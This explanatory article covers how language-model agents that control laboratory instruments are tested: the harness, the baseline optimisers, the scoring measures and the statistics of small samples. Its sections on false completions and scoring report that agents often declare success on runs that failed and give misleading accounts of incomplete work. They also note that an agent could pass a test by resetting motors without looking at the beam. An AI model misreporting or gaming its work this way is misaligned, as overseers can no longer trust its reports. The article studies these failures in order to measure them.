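# How language-model agents are tested on closed-loop control of laboratory instruments

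## What closed-loop instrument control is and how an agent does it

Closed-loop instrument control means adjusting laboratory equipment by repeatedly changing a setting, measuring the result, and using that measurement to choose the next change. For a long time, people or small electronic circuits did this. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language-model agents, which are software that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, issue commands to other programs and read the results.

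The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer works in an open loop, because it heats from six to nine whatever the room's temperature. With a thermostat, the room's temperature controls the boiler, and the boiler changes the room's temperature. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the first chapter of a control textbook's companion wiki, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, and an open loop as what remains when the cycle is broken. Feedback makes a system more robust, so the thermostat compensates when somebody leaves a window open. But a badly designed loop can become unstable, and sensor noise affects the behaviour of the whole system.

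Instrument control is closed-loop when a reading changes what happens next. A script that steps a laser's current through fifty preset values and then plots the result is automated but open-loop, even if a language model wrote it.

### One cycle, step by step

*I gave Claude a laser*, an online post by an experimental physicist, describes a very simple case. The physicist wired a power supply to a cheap red laser diode, pointed the diode at an optical power meter, and gave Anthropic's model Claude commands to operate both instruments. One task was to reach an output of 5 milliwatts as quickly as possible.

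The harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its commands and keeps the log. It begins each cycle by sending the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available commands and the record so far. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a command and its arguments, such as setting the current to 20 milliamps. Other software translates the request for the supply, which takes 20 milliamps as its setpoint, the value it should reach. The current rises, the diode warms a little and the light settles. A second call fetches the read-back, which is the current that the supply reports delivering, and a third fetches the optical power, here about 6 milliwatts. The harness adds these numbers to the record and sends it all to the model again. The power is above the 5-milliwatt target, so the next call sets a lower current.

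Claude used binary search, halving the remaining range each time, in all three runs of this task. One run ended at 4.992 milliwatts after 16 steps and 90 seconds. Another took about three minutes because the model kept making adjustments too small to distinguish from the meter's noise, a well-known drawback of feedback control.

The model itself does not change between steps, so whatever a run has revealed about the apparatus is kept only in the record that the harness sends back. That record need not be numerical. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), models aligned laser beams by turning motorised mirrors. The observation after each action was a camera image, and each reply contained a command, working notes and a decision on whether the task was finished. A run stopped when the model declared the task complete or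 had used up its evaluation budget of 50 to 100 actions, depending on the task.

### Searched settings and hardware parameters

In the laser example, the current is a searched setting, which is a quantity the agent varies to move the objective. The objective is the measured quantity that the agent wants to raise, lower or bring to a target. A hardware parameter is a property or setting of the apparatus that the search takes as given, such as a safe range, a motor's sensitivity or a voltage limit. An agent can get hardware parameters in different ways, and how it gets them affects how to interpret any test.

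Sometimes the prompt supplies information about the instrument, and sometimes the agent has to measure it. In *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language*, Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher (2024) asked models to bring an electron beam to a chosen position and size by setting five magnets, and gave the allowed range of each magnet in the prompt. Lopez and colleagues gave their agents the limits of the mirror motors but didn't tell them how far a given turn would move the beam, so the agents had to turn a mirror a little and observe how far the beam moved.

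The agent sometimes guesses a setting, as Claude did with the physicist's power supply. A laser diode passes almost no current until the voltage across it is high enough, so the supply raises its voltage until the requested current flows or the voltage reaches a ceiling called the compliance voltage. If it reaches the ceiling first, the supply is voltage-limited, and raising the current setpoint has no effect. Nobody had told Claude what ceiling this diode needed. In one run it chose 3 volts and got the same light at a setpoint of 140 milliamps as at 10.

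Which quantities fall into each category depends on what is doing the search. A conventional optimiser varies only the settings on its list, but an agent that has a command for the voltage can move the voltage from one category to the other mid-run. In another of the physicist's runs, Claude read back less current than it had asked for, so it raised the voltage limit from 5 volts to 8 and then to 12. This is an advantage for agents, but only if the software returns the reading that reveals the problem, which here was the measured current.

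### The software between model and instrument

A tool call passes through several layers on its way to the hardware. The driver, at the bottom, handles the instrument's own command language. In the physicist's arrangement small Python programs sat above the drivers so that the supply and the meter could be addressed in the same style. Above them a server held the connections and offered each function of each instrument to other programs. A tool interface then presented those functions to the model as named commands with one-line descriptions, using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The harness came last. (Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes an attempt to standardise the driver layer across laboratories.)

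Each layer spares the model some detail, and each can drop a detail that the model needs.

Bench supplies commonly show on the front panel whether voltage or current is the active limit, so a person can see it at a glance. If the driver has no command for reading that indicator, the model can only infer the state by comparing the setpoint with the read-back, and it has to generate that check itself.

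The server can mismatch results and requests. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, connected an agent to a platform that mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The messages carried no identifiers, so the agent could have received a plausible measurement from the wrong mixture with no sign of an error. To prevent this, they ran the experiments one at a time and made the interface check that the returned recipe matched the submitted one before it released the measurement.

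Tool descriptions can mislead in less obvious ways. The physicist's tool for the current listed a range of 0 to 5 amps, which was the range of the power supply. The top of that range was far too high for the diode, at least 250 times the current at which it started lasing, which was somewhere between 10 and 20 milliamps. The available tools can also depend on the user. On the X-ray beamline platform in *Lightfall* (2026), commands that move devices appear when a staff member has logged in.

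The harness sets how much the agent may do and what counts as a failure. The physicist's harness reset every instrument to zero before each run and stopped the run after 50 steps. Kaiser and colleagues let a model try again when the software could not parse its reply, and ended the run after a second failure. The smallest Llama 2 model averaged 3 of 50 steps with one of their prompts, so its score measures its trouble with formatting as much as any skill at tuning. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude more generally that a score belongs to the whole tested system, which they write as S = (M, H, E, U) for the model, harness, environment, and user who delegates the task.

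### The methods used for comparison

A baseline is a method run on the same task as the agent so that their results can be compared. Four baselines are common.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every untried setting x. An acquisition function combines the two into a score for each setting. One common choice is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + κσ(x), where a larger κ gives more weight to poorly explored regions. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which a measurement at x should beat the best result so far, counting shortfalls as zero. The method takes few measurements but needs a number to optimise. In the simulated versions of their tasks, Lopez and colleagues gave it the alignment error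 computed from the simulator's internal state, while the language model saw only rendered images. The optimiser therefore had better information than the language model, at least wherever the alignment error changed from one setting to the next.

In reinforcement-learning-trained optimisation, a neural network learns in advance from many tuning runs, generally in simulation. A reward signal strengthens the choices that brought the measurement closer to the target. The trained network then proposes settings on the real task without further training. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023) compares this approach with Bayesian optimisation, which starts each task fresh. The trained network is fast to use, but it needs either a simulator good enough to train in or days of training on the instrument itself, and a new task can mean new training.

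Extremum seeking needs no statistical model or training. In its classic form, it adds a small oscillation to a setting, x + a·sin(ωt), and checks whether the objective f rises and falls in step. Multiplying the measured objective by sin(ωt) and averaging over many cycles gives approximately a·f′(x)/2, which has the same sign as the local slope. The method then slowly shifts x uphill, or downhill to minimise f. With several settings, each oscillates at its own frequency. The method can follow a drifting target, but it measures only the slope near the current settings.

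Random search draws each new setting from a fixed distribution and ignores all earlier measurements. It serves as a minimal baseline, but an agent that beats it may still do worse than leaving the settings alone. Kaiser and colleagues tested both, along with other methods, in an accelerator simulator. After 50 steps, the average distance from the target beam over nine runs was 16 micrometres for the trained network, 100 for Bayesian optimisation, 457 for extremum seeking, 1,967 when the magnets were left alone and 7,677 for random search. Random search presumably did worst because most settings within the allowed ranges throw the beam far off, while the starting settings did not.

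### From self-driving laboratories to language models

Optimisation algorithms were controlling laboratory equipment well before language models were. By 2003, accelerator physicists were using a simple numerical method, the Nelder–Mead simplex, for automatic tuning. Chemists and materials scientists later built "self-driving laboratories", where robots prepare and measure samples and an algorithm, often Bayesian optimisation, picks the next experiment. ChemOS, software for coordinating such a laboratory, dates from 2018, and a mobile robotic chemist followed in 2020. People still had to state the objective, choose the variables and connect the parts.

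Coscientist (2023) let a language model control more of this process. It gave GPT-4 web search, instrument documentation, code execution and laboratory automation, which the system used to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. A year later, Kaiser and colleagues tested 14 models in simulation in a narrower role, as the optimiser. The best of these models, all now long out of date, was GPT-4 Turbo, which removed about half of the initial beam error on average, against 99% for the trained network and 93% for Bayesian optimisation.

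### Three roles for the model

Current systems use the language model in three different ways, and reports do not always make plain which one they tested.

In the first, the model chooses every action, as in the laser diode, mirror and magnet tasks above, so any misreading can affect what it does next.

In the second role, the model sets up a conventional optimiser and supervises it. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, mapped films of nanoparticles at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. One agent operated the beamline, one analysed the scattering patterns and one configured gpCAM, a Gaussian-process program that picked the next spot on the sample to measure. The team changed the objective, the noise model and the acquisition function during the experiments, but gpCAM still calculated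 which points to measure. Möller and colleagues separate supervising from choosing points further. Their agent writes a program that runs the whole optimisation loop, and a monitor wakes the agent when something in the output calls for judgement. This role can overlap with the first. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent at the centre of the loop that consults a Bayesian program and can change the program's settings during the run.

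In the third role, the model experiments and then writes a fixed controller that runs without it. *Holding the Light* (2026), from the quantum computer company QuEra, describes one case. Claude worked on a test laser that sometimes loses its exact frequency, and wrote a deterministic program that finds the frequency again without calling a language model. In Hellert's *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote the start-up procedure of a simulated accelerator, and a harness that the agent could not edit scored each version on 50 randomly perturbed machines.

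A score earned in one role is weak evidence about performance in another, partly because the roles work at different speeds. A model in the first role that takes five seconds per decision cannot correct a disturbance that does its damage in a millisecond, but a program it wrote beforehand might. The scores also measure different things. QuEra's program brought the laser back on target in 695 of 700 trials, which is good evidence that the program is reliable but does not measure how often Claude, starting afresh, would write one as good. QuEra's staff also reviewed every step and more than once stopped the agent from pursuing a mistake. Measuring how well a model writes such programs requires having it write them repeatedly, as in Hellert's comparison, which ran three independent campaigns for each model. In the second role, a strong optimiser can make up for a mediocre supervisor, and a badly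 chosen objective can waste a strong optimiser, so the final score does not separate the supervisor's contribution from the optimiser's.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares different roles for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on a shared benchmark of optimisation problems such as database tuning and chip layout, with no physical instruments. The model scored 0.569 (higher is better) when it controlled the whole search, 0.516 when it could only steer a Gaussian-process optimiser, and 0.501 when it wrote an optimiser in advance for problems it had not seen. TuRBO, a conventional optimiser, scored 0.475 from the same starting measurements. When the model handled only the opening of the search and TuRBO took over, the score was 0.570, about the same as when the model controlled the whole search. The gaps are modest and come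 from one model on a small set of tasks, so the ranking could well differ on a laser or a microscope. The optimisers that the model wrote in advance also varied widely in quality between independent attempts.

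## How performance is scored, and how many runs a score needs

Comparing an agent with an optimiser means deciding what to count, where each run should start and how many runs to make, and each decision can change the result. Switching from one reasonable measure to another can change which model ranks first. With ten runs per model, the number Lopez and colleagues made on each of their optical tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of several successes between models.

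### One run through every measure

Suppose an agent has ten steps to steer a laser beam onto a target by turning a mirror. The error e is the distance from the beam to the target, and it starts at e₀ = 100 micrometres. A run succeeds if the beam ends within 10 micrometres of the target. One invented run takes a direct route, with errors of 60, 30, 14, 9, 7, 8, 8, 9, 7 and 8 after the ten steps. Another wanders, with errors of 110, 140, 120, 95, 90, 70, 50, 30, 17 and 8. Each step takes six seconds and costs 10 cents in model fees. The wandering agent's second command exceeds the mirror's permitted range. Both agents declare success at the end, and a separate camera confirms the final error in each run.

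| Measure | Formula | Direct run | Wandering run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final error | e₁₀ | 8 µm | 8 µm |
| Success against a threshold | e₁₀ ≤ 10 µm | yes | yes |
| Normalised improvement | (e₁₀ − e₀) / e₀ | −92% | −92% |
| Summed error relative to doing nothing | (e₁ + … + e₁₀) / (10 × e₀) | 16% | 73% |
| Steps to target | first step with e ≤ 10 µm | 4 | 10 |
| Time to target | steps × 6 seconds | 24 s | 60 s |
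| Cost to target | steps × 10 cents | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| False completion | success declared, independent error above 10 µm | no | no |
| Limit violations | commands outside the range / all commands | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Final error describes the state in which the agent leaves the instrument, but not the instrument's starting state or how the agent got from one to the other. It also depends on the last step, and the direct run, for example, had an error of 7 micrometres one step before the end. Some tests therefore report the lowest error reached instead. This is fair if the harness restores the best setting afterwards, but otherwise it overstates the agent's performance.

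A threshold makes results easy to state, but a limit of 10 micrometres passes a run at 9.9 and fails one at 10.1. The limit should depend on what the experiment needs. At 5 micrometres, both invented runs would fail. Kaiser and colleagues used a lenient threshold, counting a run as successful if the beam error fell by at least 40 micrometres from a starting error that averaged about 2,000.

Normalised improvement makes easy and hard starts more comparable. Negative values are better and −100% is perfect, but positive values have no limit, so a few bad runs can dominate an average. In the accelerator test, the small model Mistral 7B averaged +803% with one prompt, with a spread of ±869 points. A run that starts close to the target also gets little credit. Going from 10 micrometres to 8 scores only −20%, although the beam ends where it does in the two invented runs.

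The summed error is the first row of the table that distinguishes the runs. Doing nothing scores 100%, and lower is better. The best language model in the accelerator test scored 67% and the trained network 3%. But the measure penalises steps an agent takes to learn something. In one of Lopez and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol moved a beam away from where it seemed aligned and then back to check the alignment, which is good practice but raises the summed error.

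Some tests sum the lowest error so far at each step instead of the current error. The wandering run then scores 66%, and its excursion to 140 micrometres does not affect the score. This is reasonable when each step is a separate experiment, such as mixing a new sample, but less so when a large error means that a beam is hitting the wall of a vacuum pipe.

In *LEAPBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this best-so-far version to see how much the choice of measure matters. Language models proposed up to 30 designs per task, such as recipes for growing cells, and a statistical model trained on published experiments scored each one. Pareto, the company that built the benchmark, reports in *Introducing LEAPBench* that the top-ranked model changed on 53% of the 45 biology tasks when the scoring switched from the final result to the whole curve. On many of those tasks the two winners finished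 within 1% of each other, but the model that won on the whole curve reached its optimum in a median of 7 tries, against 15 for the other.

Steps to target has no value for a run that never reaches the target. Leaving such runs out makes an unreliable method look better than it is, so a paper should also report the share of runs that reached the target. A run that reaches the target briefly by luck also counts unless the rule requires the error to stay low for several steps. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) avoids an arbitrary target by using its own system's score at a fixed budget, and reports how many times as many measurements each competitor needs to match that score. On a set of chemistry tasks, a language model working alone needed 5.97 times as many. The ratio is easy to interpret, but it depends on the reference system and budget.

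An agent can stop early because it has finished or because it is wrong, so the number of steps it takes before stopping is a separate measure.

### False completions and broken limits

If the separate camera had measured the beam at 14 micrometres, the direct run would have been a false completion. Over many runs, the rate of false completions can be calculated as a share of all runs, of the runs in which the agent declared success, or of the runs that failed. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, reports the last two rates and how often agents declare success.

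The false completion rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated as a share of declared successes or of failed runs. On one of Lopez and colleagues' tasks, aligning a two-mirror optical cavity, three models succeeded in 9, 6 and 0 of 10 runs, and all three declared completion every time. Their false completion rates are 10%, 40% and 100% of declared successes, but 100% of failed runs for every model. The first measure helps a user judge how far to trust a declaration, while the second shows whether the agent ever notices a failure. None of the models noticed one here, although the best model had only one failed run.

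Agents can miss failures that are visible in the images they receive. *RUIBench* gave a fresh judge only the final images that an agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of the false claims of success by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 80.9% of those by OpenAI's Codex. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. Reporting failed actions to the agent only lowered the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2%. An action can succeed even when the task fails, as when a motor moves exactly as instructed but leaves the beam in the wrong place.

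Scoring limit violations similarly requires separating the commands an agent attempts from those the hardware carries out. Lopez and colleagues' software rejected out-of-range commands and asked the model for another, so a violation led only to a retry. A test that counts only damage would give such an agent a clean record, mainly because the software blocked its violations.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that also accounts for the severity of violations: 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations), where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If one run in five contains a violation of severity 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The paper leaves this score out of its overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still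 average well. For a laboratory, the largest overshoot in any run is worth reporting beside the score.

### Choosing the starting states

The same agent can score very well or very badly depending on where its runs start. If a run starts close to the target, even doing nothing can succeed, while a run that starts too far away may have no signal at all. Results are therefore hard to interpret without the range of starting points. Scores for doing nothing and for random search from the same starting points show how hard those starts were.

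Lopez and colleagues' design is a good example. For each task they drew ten misalignments uniformly from a stated range, hid them from the agents, and used the same ten for every model and for the conventional methods in simulation. For the interferometer, the range was up to one and a half turns of each motor horizontally and one turn vertically, in either direction, which is enough to push a beam off the camera.

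Random sampling prevents testers from picking starting states that suit their favourite method, even unintentionally. Giving every method the same starting states prevents one from getting an easier set. Hiding these states from the agent matters because motors usually report their positions. If the aligned state is position zero and the test begins by moving the mirrors away from it, an agent can succeed by sending everything back to zero without looking at the beam.

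On real hardware, runs can start from only approximately the same state, because motors slip and the apparatus drifts as the room warms. If one model's runs all take place in the morning and another's all in the afternoon, drift can be mistaken for a difference in skill. Alternating the models from run to run avoids this.

Testers also have to choose how to divide their runs between different starts and repeats of the same start. Kaiser and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt nine times, with three repeats on each of three versions of the task. Repeats from one start measure how much the model varies, but new starts are needed to test how widely its ability extends. Nine runs from three starts therefore give less information about other starts than nine runs from nine starts.

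### Scoring with a separate instrument

An agent can raise an instrument's reading without improving the quantity the reading is meant to measure. Suppose an agent must set a laser to 5 milliwatts using a power meter that also picks up 0.3 milliwatts of room light. It will stop when the meter reads 5.0, although the laser is at 4.7. Scoring the run with the same meter would wrongly count it as a success.

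If an agent tries ten equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest reading, noise makes that reading exceed the true value by an average of about 1.5 times the noise's standard deviation. Measuring the chosen setting again removes this bias, but it doesn't remove the effect of room light, which requires a different instrument or a calibration done beforehand.

Lopez and colleagues scored the interferometer task by calculating the final beam positions from the motor commands, not from the agents' camera images. The calculation relied on earlier measurements of how each motor moved its beam. It worked even when a beam was out of view, and the agents never saw the score. The calculated position is wrong if a motor slips, but the researchers also inspected the final images by hand, which can catch some of these errors.

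An agent's own report can't replace an independent check of the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. Having a second language model read the transcript may not help much, because such judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). The same paper found a false success rate of 3% where an independent process could check the agent's actions, compared with 44–52% elsewhere. These were office and customer-service tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to instruments, but the remedy does, since a laboratory usually has a second sensor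 that can provide an independent check.

### What a handful of runs can show

A success count gives an estimate of an underlying success rate, and a confidence interval shows how precise that estimate is. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the success rate at which at least the observed number of successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which at most that number would occur 2.5% of the time. For three successes in three runs, the lower end is the solution to p³ = 0.025, about 29%, and the upper end is 100%.

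| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 695 of 700 | 99.3% | 98.3% to 99.8% |

With three runs per task, as in the physicist's test of the laser diode, an agent can score at most three out of three, and even that score is compatible with failing two times in three. The scores of 9 of 10 and 6 of 10 are two of the cavity results above. Only the last row, from QuEra's laser program, supports a claim of high reliability.

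Even if an agent succeeds every time, it takes many runs to show that its success rate is high. The lower end of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval rises above 50% after six straight successes, above 90% after 36, and above 99% after 368.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that once the success rate is known, the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Runs that share a starting state, a prompt or a badly adjusted lens break this assumption, and the interval is then usually too narrow.

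A single run is not enough even when the model's "temperature" is set to zero, where it should always choose the likeliest next word. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each agent on 500 programming problems. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and scores still varied at temperature zero. Small numerical differences in the software that runs the model were enough to change the course of a run, often within the first few percent of its text. Scores vary much more with ten starts than with 500. With ten, an agent with a true success rate of 75% would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

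### Comparing two methods

A score of 9 out of 10 against 6 out of 10 is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. If the 20 runs are independent, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large when the two models are equally good. The five failures can be distributed among the 20 runs in 15,504 ways, and 4,704 of these produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. This gives p = 0.30, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 90% requires 32 to 38 runs per model, depending on the method of calculation. For 80% against 90%, it requires about 200 runs per model.

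However, Lopez and colleagues' models faced the same ten starts, so a paired test, which compares the models start by start, is appropriate and Fisher's test is not. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test, a paired test that ignores every task on which both settings give the same result. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of tasks that only the first setting solves and c is the number that only the second solves. With only ten starts, an exact version of the test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, is better.

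With totals of 9 and 6, the better model's single failure may have come on a start that the other model also failed, which gives b = 3, c = 0 and p = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. Or it may have come on a start that the other model solved, which gives b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.375. Neither result is convincing. For any pair of models, the smallest number of disagreements that can bring the exact test below 0.05 is six, all in the same direction. The comparison between the cavity model that failed all ten runs and the one that succeeded nine times does fall below 0.05, with p = 0.004.

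Pairing helps more when testers record the size of each error instead of only whether the run succeeded. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences between two methods by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same method. Ten paired final errors can be enough to show a difference between two methods when ten yes-or-no outcomes are not, which is a good reason to publish the result for every start.

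### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Recent work on agents commonly uses two measures to distinguish whether an agent can do a task from whether it does so reliably. For k runs of the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all succeed. Pass^k matters more to a laboratory that leaves an agent in charge overnight and needs it to succeed every time at tasks such as aligning a laser. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n.

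Suppose the agent that produced the direct run repeats the task five times from the same start and succeeds four times. Its pass@2 is 100%, since any two runs include a success. Its pass^2 is 60%, since both runs succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, and its pass^5 is zero.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency differently, as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. Here p = 0.8, so the score is 0.36. The score is lowest at p = 0.5. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. A companion score measures consistency in resource use. If the five runs take 10, 8, 9, 7 and 6 steps, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the score is exp(−1.4/8), or 0.84.

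If runs are independent and the success rate is fixed, pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is that rate raised to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real runs often depart from this. Averaging over easy and hard tasks causes a further departure. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% of them five times out of five and 88% at least once, but it actually solved 15.5% and 52.9%. It solved some problems reliably, a sizeable group only sometimes, and others never. For an instrument, this is a reason to repeat runs from each of several starting conditions, to see which always work and which depend on luck.

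The gap also exists in stronger models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5, now an old model, on ordinary computer tasks. In ten attempts per task, it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. Some of the inconsistency came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share that the agent solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. An instrument test with the instruction "align the beam" and no required precision will have the same problem.

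Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. Over the 24 months in which the models were released, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only a little. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of them scored 80.5%. The questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy ones would be, because each group was developed from a question that at least one of five models had failed in testing. The benchmark does not measure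 instrument control, since its questions involve no tools or long sequences of actions. But 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text, and this matters for any agent that aligns a laser using a camera image.

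## Why a feedback search gets stuck and why starting guesses matter

An agent can respond sensibly to every measurement and still finish with a poor result, because it only gets feedback on what it varies. If the measurement is f(x, h), where x is the settings the agent searches and h is the hardware parameters, a search that holds h at h₀ can at best find the maximum of f(x, h₀). The maximum over both x and h may be at a very different x.

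Suppose x is the position of a microscope's lens and h is the height of the stage under the sample, in arbitrary units. The image is sharpest when x = 2h, and the lamp lights the sample best at h = 4. One formula for the reading with these properties is f(x, h) = exp(−(h − 4)²/8) × exp(−(x − 2h)²/2). The highest reading is 1, at h = 4 and x = 8. If the stage is left at h = 1, the best lens position is x = 2, where the reading is 0.32, and moving the lens to x = 8 drops the reading to practically zero. Measurements at this stage height correctly lead the search to x = 2, six units from the lens position that gives the highest reading.

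This function has only one peak. The search gets stuck because it never moves the stage. With the lens at x = 2, raising h from 1 to 1.2 would increase the reading from 0.32 to 0.35, which would be a first sign that the stage affects the reading.

### Two peaks and three restarts

A search can also get stuck when h is right. For example, the function f(x) = 0.6 exp(−(x − 2)²/2) + exp(−(x − 8)²/2), for x between 0 and 10, has a peak of height 0.6 at x = 2 and a higher one of height 1 at x = 8. Between them the reading falls to 0.02 at about x = 4.9.

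A hill climber tries a small step in each direction, moves if the reading improves and stops when neither step helps. It ends on the lower peak if it starts below 4.9 and on the higher peak if it starts above 4.9. These two ranges of starting points are the basins of the two peaks. If every starting point is equally likely, 49% of runs fail to reach the higher peak. Once the climber is on the lower peak at x = 2, only a jump of between 5 and 7 units to the right lands on a higher reading.

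Keeping the best of three independent restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.49³, or 88%, and keeping the best of five succeeds 97% of the time. Each restart takes more measurements, though, and sampling the range before climbing takes fewer. Readings at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 are 0.08, 0.53, 0.02, 0.88 and 0.14, so a climb from the best of them, 7.5, reaches the good peak. Those five points could miss a much narrower good peak.

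Restarts help much less when every run uses the same guess at h, because that guess may be wrong. Suppose a guess at h is right 60% of the time, and a run succeeds 51% of the time with the right h and never with a wrong one. If all runs share one guess, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.49³), or 53%, and no number of restarts can raise it above 60%. If each run makes its own independent guess, a single run succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.51, or 31%, and the chance of at least one success is 67% with three runs and 97% with ten.

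Runs of the same language model lie somewhere between these cases, because they draw their guesses from the same training. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 tune 12 settings of a program that predicts income from census records. Plain hill climbing scored 0.9314 on average after about 13 evaluations. Three parallel searchers, each told to look in a different region, scored 0.9313 after about 33. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse setting to cross a valley, also scored 0.9313. All of them ended in much the same region. CMA-ES, a conventional method that adapts the size and direction of its random steps, found a slightly better result (0.9317) in a region that none of the model's runs reached.

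Those differences are tiny, and there were only three runs of each kind. A simpler version of the system, which showed the model only past settings and scores, gives a clearer example of a shared mistake. In all three runs, the model left one weight close to 1, although one class in the data was about three times as common as the other. Repeated runs did not correct this mistake, but with access to a breakdown of the results, the model set the weight to between 3 and 4.

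### Six conditions that people call a local maximum

People often say an agent is "stuck in a local maximum" when its readings stop improving, but they use the phrase for at least six conditions that need different remedies.

| Condition | What is happening | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| True local maximum | Every nearby setting is worse, but a distant one is better | Steps in either direction lower the reading, and a search from a distant start ends higher |
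| Plateau | The searched setting has no effect in this region | Steps in either direction change nothing, but a large move or a change to another searched setting does |
| Ceiling set by a parameter nobody varies | Another part of the apparatus limits the result | The read-back falls short of the setpoint, or changing the suspected parameter moves the reading |
| False target | The reading looks right for the wrong reason | A second instrument disagrees, or the reading responds to a deliberate change in a way the real target would not |
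| Adjustments smaller than the noise | Each step changes the objective by less than the readings scatter | Repeated readings at one setting vary as much as readings at different settings |
| Stopping early | The search ended while it could still improve | Another step in the same direction raises the reading |

A useful first check is to repeat the current measurement several times, then measure one clear step to each side. If both sides are lower, the setting is a peak, though not necessarily the best one. If one side is higher, the search stopped early. If neither side differs, the cause could be a plateau, a ceiling or noise.

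Ruling out noise requires comparing the change a step makes in the reading with the scatter of repeated readings. If δ is that change and σ is the standard deviation of repeated readings, averaging n readings at each of two settings gives a difference with a standard error of σ√(2/n). For δ to be at least twice the standard error, n must be at least 8σ²/δ². Near the good peak of the two-peak example, moving from 8 to 8.1 lowers the reading by 0.005. With σ = 0.01, detecting this takes 32 readings at each setting. Moving to 8.5 lowers the reading by 0.12, which one reading at each setting is enough to detect. An agent that keeps making tiny adjustments should usually take bigger steps before it takes more readings.

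A ceiling and a plateau can both produce a long row of identical readings, but the read-back often distinguishes them. On a plateau, the instrument reaches the value the agent requests, but the change has no effect, as when a laser beam misses the detector entirely. Under a ceiling, the instrument may never reach that value, as with the laser diode whose voltage limit held the current down. Sweeping the setpoint up and then down also helps. Under a ceiling, the reading climbs with the setpoint and then abruptly stops, and on the way back down it stays flat until the limit no longer applies. If the read-back looks normal, the remaining test is to change the parameter suspected of causing the limit, within its safe range.

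Approaching from both sides also reveals slack in a motor. If the best position is at 40 steps when the motor arrives from below and 46 when it arrives from above, the step counter does not reliably give the mirror's position. An agent that returns to the best step count may miss the best position.

A false target is the hardest of the six to notice because the feedback signal indicates success. For instance, a laser can stay locked to the wrong resonance. A separate sensor can reveal the error, both during a run and when the run is scored. The agent can also make a change whose effect it can predict and check whether the result matches.

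### Told, guessed or measured

When the instructions supply a hardware parameter's value, the agent doesn't need to measure it, and the value is the same in every run. This makes runs comparable, but an error in the value affects all of them. The value can also be correct but for a different device, as the current range in the laser diode test was.

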